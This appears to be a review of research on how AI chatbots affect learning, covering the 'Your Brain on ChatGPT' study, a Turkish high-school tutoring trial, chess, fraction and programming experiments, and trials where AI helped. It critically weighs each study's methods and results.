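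The paper's results section and discussion conflict on whether people who had used ChatGPT for three sessions could quote an essay they had written unaided minutes earlier. The discussion reports that they could not, which would be striking evidence of a lasting effect, while the results section indicates no visible damage to their memory for these essays. The results section fits the rest of the data better. The ChatGPT group also failed to quote from their essays in session 1, when they were using it for the first time in the study, and by session 3 most of them could quote even the essays they had written with its help. Only the original interview records could show which section is right.

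The researchers base the term "cognitive debt" on another finding, which they call preliminary. Former ChatGPT users kept to a narrow set of ideas and reused phrases common in earlier ChatGPT-assisted essays. The paper's examples include "before speaking" and "perfect society". But those essays responded to prompts about whether we should "think before we speak" and whether "a perfect society" is possible, so the phrases may come from the prompts.

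### Press coverage and later versions

In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann answered "No!" when asked whether the study shows that AI makes people "dumber". They asked journalists to avoid words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", and phrases such as "brain scans" and "LLMs [large language models] make you stop thinking". They said the paper did not use this vocabulary, but it has a subsection headed "Cognitive 'Deficiency'" and says that removing AI "significantly impaired" former ChatGPT users. By late June, Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* had reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into a small experiment.

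The researchers have since toned down one of their claims. In the June paper, they described "a likely decrease in learning skills", but in the summary on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, they refer to "potential changes in learning skills" that need further study. On the website, they also ask readers to treat all the conclusions as preliminary, but they still state that ChatGPT users did worse at all levels.

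According to the FAQ, peer review had begun and could take up to two years. An index of preprints lists a version of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* dated 31 December 2025, and its suggested citation, from July 2026, still names no journal. The abstract is unchanged from June and still credits the people who switched to ChatGPT with "higher memory recall", which the results section contradicts. The revision is unlikely to be a reply to the commentary by Stanković and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time.

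Other researchers have adopted the term "cognitive debt" and changed its meaning. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate work become less able to do it alone and so delegate more. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Storey uses the term in software engineering for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. That loss could occur even if none of the team's members had become worse at thinking.

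## Randomised experiments: a Turkish high school and later trials

Kosmyna and colleagues' evidence for lasting harm came from nine people rewriting essays on old topics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which students at a high school in Turkey were given AI tutors in the autumn of 2023. The researchers first posted the results in July 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and had added "without guardrails" to the title by the time the journal PNAS published the paper.

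### How the Turkish trial worked

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both practice and exam scores counted towards students' grades.

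The groups differed only in the practice period. The control group used textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had much longer instructions. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. Their main analysis covers 839 students. It leaves out honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, and students who did not complete a background survey.

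In one practice problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The researchers gave GPT Base the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's requests. GPT Tutor also received the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps leading to it, and a mistake to watch for, which was taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. The researchers told GPT Tutor to ask for the student's own working first, give small hints, and never reveal the full solution.

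### Better practice, worse exams

The table gives average scores out of 100. Each AI group's figure is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of its tool, adjusted for differences such as previous grades and teacher.

| Group | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% below the control group, which is a gap of about five points out of 100 because scores were low overall. The 17% figure is widely quoted but imprecise, as the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from 3% to 30%. The researchers had committed in advance to a simpler comparison of group averages, which gives a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

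GPT Tutor students scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but about the same on the exam. The safeguards prevented most or all of the harm but produced no clear benefit. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against overlooking this distinction.

Students did not notice the effect on their learning. In surveys after each exam, the GPT Base group did not report learning less or doing worse than the control group. GPT Tutor students thought they had done better on the exam, but they had not. Self-reports like those in the two surveys of AI users could therefore miss such a loss in learning.

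### Wrong answers or missed practice?

The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Students might have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods, or because they had copied answers and missed the practice.

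Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. If GPT Base's wrong methods had misled students, exam scores should have fallen most on problems like those it usually got wrong. These methods sharply lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Students also seem to have copied answers without checking them, because GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, though arithmetic errors should be easier to spot. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to GPT Base repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer.

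GPT Base's errors may still have contributed to the lower exam scores. The researchers estimate a loss of 3.5 points for problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, though the confidence interval includes zero. Adding the estimated effects of its typical error rate brings the loss to about 5.5 points. Wrong answers could therefore account for roughly a third of the harm, but none of these estimates is precise.

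Two features of GPT Tutor could explain why it did no harm. It gave hints instead of answers, and it had correct solutions and lists of common mistakes from teachers. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two features. That would require two more groups, one whose chatbot had the teachers' material but gave full answers, and one whose chatbot gave hints without that material. The teachers' material probably explains much of the difference in practice scores between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, because the two chatbots helped students about equally on problems that GPT Base always got right.

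By the fourth session, students' most common opening message to GPT Tutor had become an attempted answer, which fits the idea that hints kept them practising. But this change could also have depended on the teachers' material, since students may be more willing to discuss their work with a tutor that is usually right.

The trial also covered only one school. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would fade within a week or grow over several years. A newer model would make fewer mistakes than the 2023 version of GPT-4, but students who copied its answers would still miss out on practice.

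Longer-term evidence has other weaknesses. The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 Chinese students in which scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20% six months after students began using AI. The full decline in entrance-exam scores took about two years to appear. The study relied on students' own reports of when they had started, and those who took up AI may have been heading for lower scores anyway.

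### Chess players with a help button

Two members of the Turkish team, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, joined Stefanos Poulidis for a longer trial, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They recruited 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, who practised online for 12 weeks. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all of them received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. The alert did not reveal the best move, but the program showed and explained it if the player missed it. One randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move at any time.

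Players without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference persisted in tests weeks after training ended, which the Turkish trial could not have shown. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, players used the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, even though they knew they were relying on it too much. Stronger players were no better protected than beginners. Among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, those with the button still learned less, but the gap was smaller.

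Both groups improved, so the button slowed learning without reversing it. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, points out that they also improved more than club members who had not used the platform. However, those members were not a randomly chosen comparison group.

The researchers emphasise who controls the help, but the kind of help also differed. The button gave players the move, while the automatic alerts left them to find it. A button that produced only hints might have reduced learning less. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that alone would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, so lost practice could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it.

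### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for harm after much briefer use. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

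| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct, control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing any mathematics. Together with an attention check, this rule removed about 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably more able. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by screening people on a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 16 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment,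 on reading comprehension, found clear differences in both correct answers and skipping.

The assistant in these experiments had the correct solutions, and people who had used it still did worse afterwards. This shows that an AI can reduce unassisted performance without misleading anyone, which the Turkish trial had left open. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in the task.

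It is less clear that the AI group had become less persistent in general. A critic excerpted on Glessmer's blog objects that participants were paid the same few dollars regardless of performance, so they had little reason to keep going once they lost the AI's help. The control group received the same pay and skipped less, so pay alone cannot explain the difference. But the AI group may have been only briefly annoyed at losing a convenient tool, and the experiments had no later test to distinguish this from a lasting change in their willingness to work.

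### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning a skill for work may have more reason to engage with the material. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

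The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

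| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

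People who used the AI in one of the last three ways did about as well as the control group or better. But these groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the table cannot show that switching from the first pattern to the last would raise a programmer's score by 47 percentage points. The quiz also came right after the tasks. Participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, so some may have had little interest in learning Trio.

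The software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when an AI does the work, but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, he points out that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that the others were 25% faster than the control group. He also questions the choice of GPT-4o when Anthropic had better models. His main objection is that learning less per task need not mean learning less overall. A programmer who learns 75% as much from each task would learn as much overall by completing a third more tasks. Goedecke does not know whether this happens in practice, and suspects that nothing fully replaces working through code by hand. Finding out whether it happens would require following programmers through months of ordinary work.

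### Trials in which AI improved learning

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without AI. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the first gain may reflect cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the test rules. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the session a week later.

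The result may differ from the one in Turkey because the tasks were different. The Turkish exam tested the same kind of problem students had practised, so copying an answer meant skipping the practice they needed. The American students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. They spent the same total time as the control group, but less of it on writing and more on reading and searching, which probably helped them answer factual questions. Only about seven students had ChatGPT do the work for them. They wrote much better essays at first, but had lost that advantage a week later.

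Contractor and Reyes also compare their results with earlier experiments. Across 14 other studies, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. They found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool, such as getting hints instead of answers. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, learners did better on later tests when the design encouraged them to do more of the thinking. In the fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step was no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

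AI can also help without answering students' questions. In a later trial by Bastani's group, students whose AI tutor chose practice problems to suit them scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on exams than students who followed the standard sequence, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that an AI tutor called LearnLM helped students in British classrooms correct mathematical misconceptions about as well as human tutors, though the trial measured only immediate results.

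In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a GPT-4 tutor with active-learning classes, in which students work on problems during the lesson. Each student experienced both conditions, a design known as a crossover trial. *Microsoft's Study and Learn Whitepaper Review* reports that learning gains with the tutor were twice as large as in class. The researchers had designed the tutor to guide students through the material in steps, as GPT Tutor did. But in Turkey a teacher had already covered the topic and the AI only helped with practice, whereas at Harvard the AI replaced the class. The Harvard result therefore shows that a carefully designed tutor can teach a lesson well, at least when learning is measured immediately afterwards. The trial did not test whether students learn more from their homework when they have a chatbot to help.
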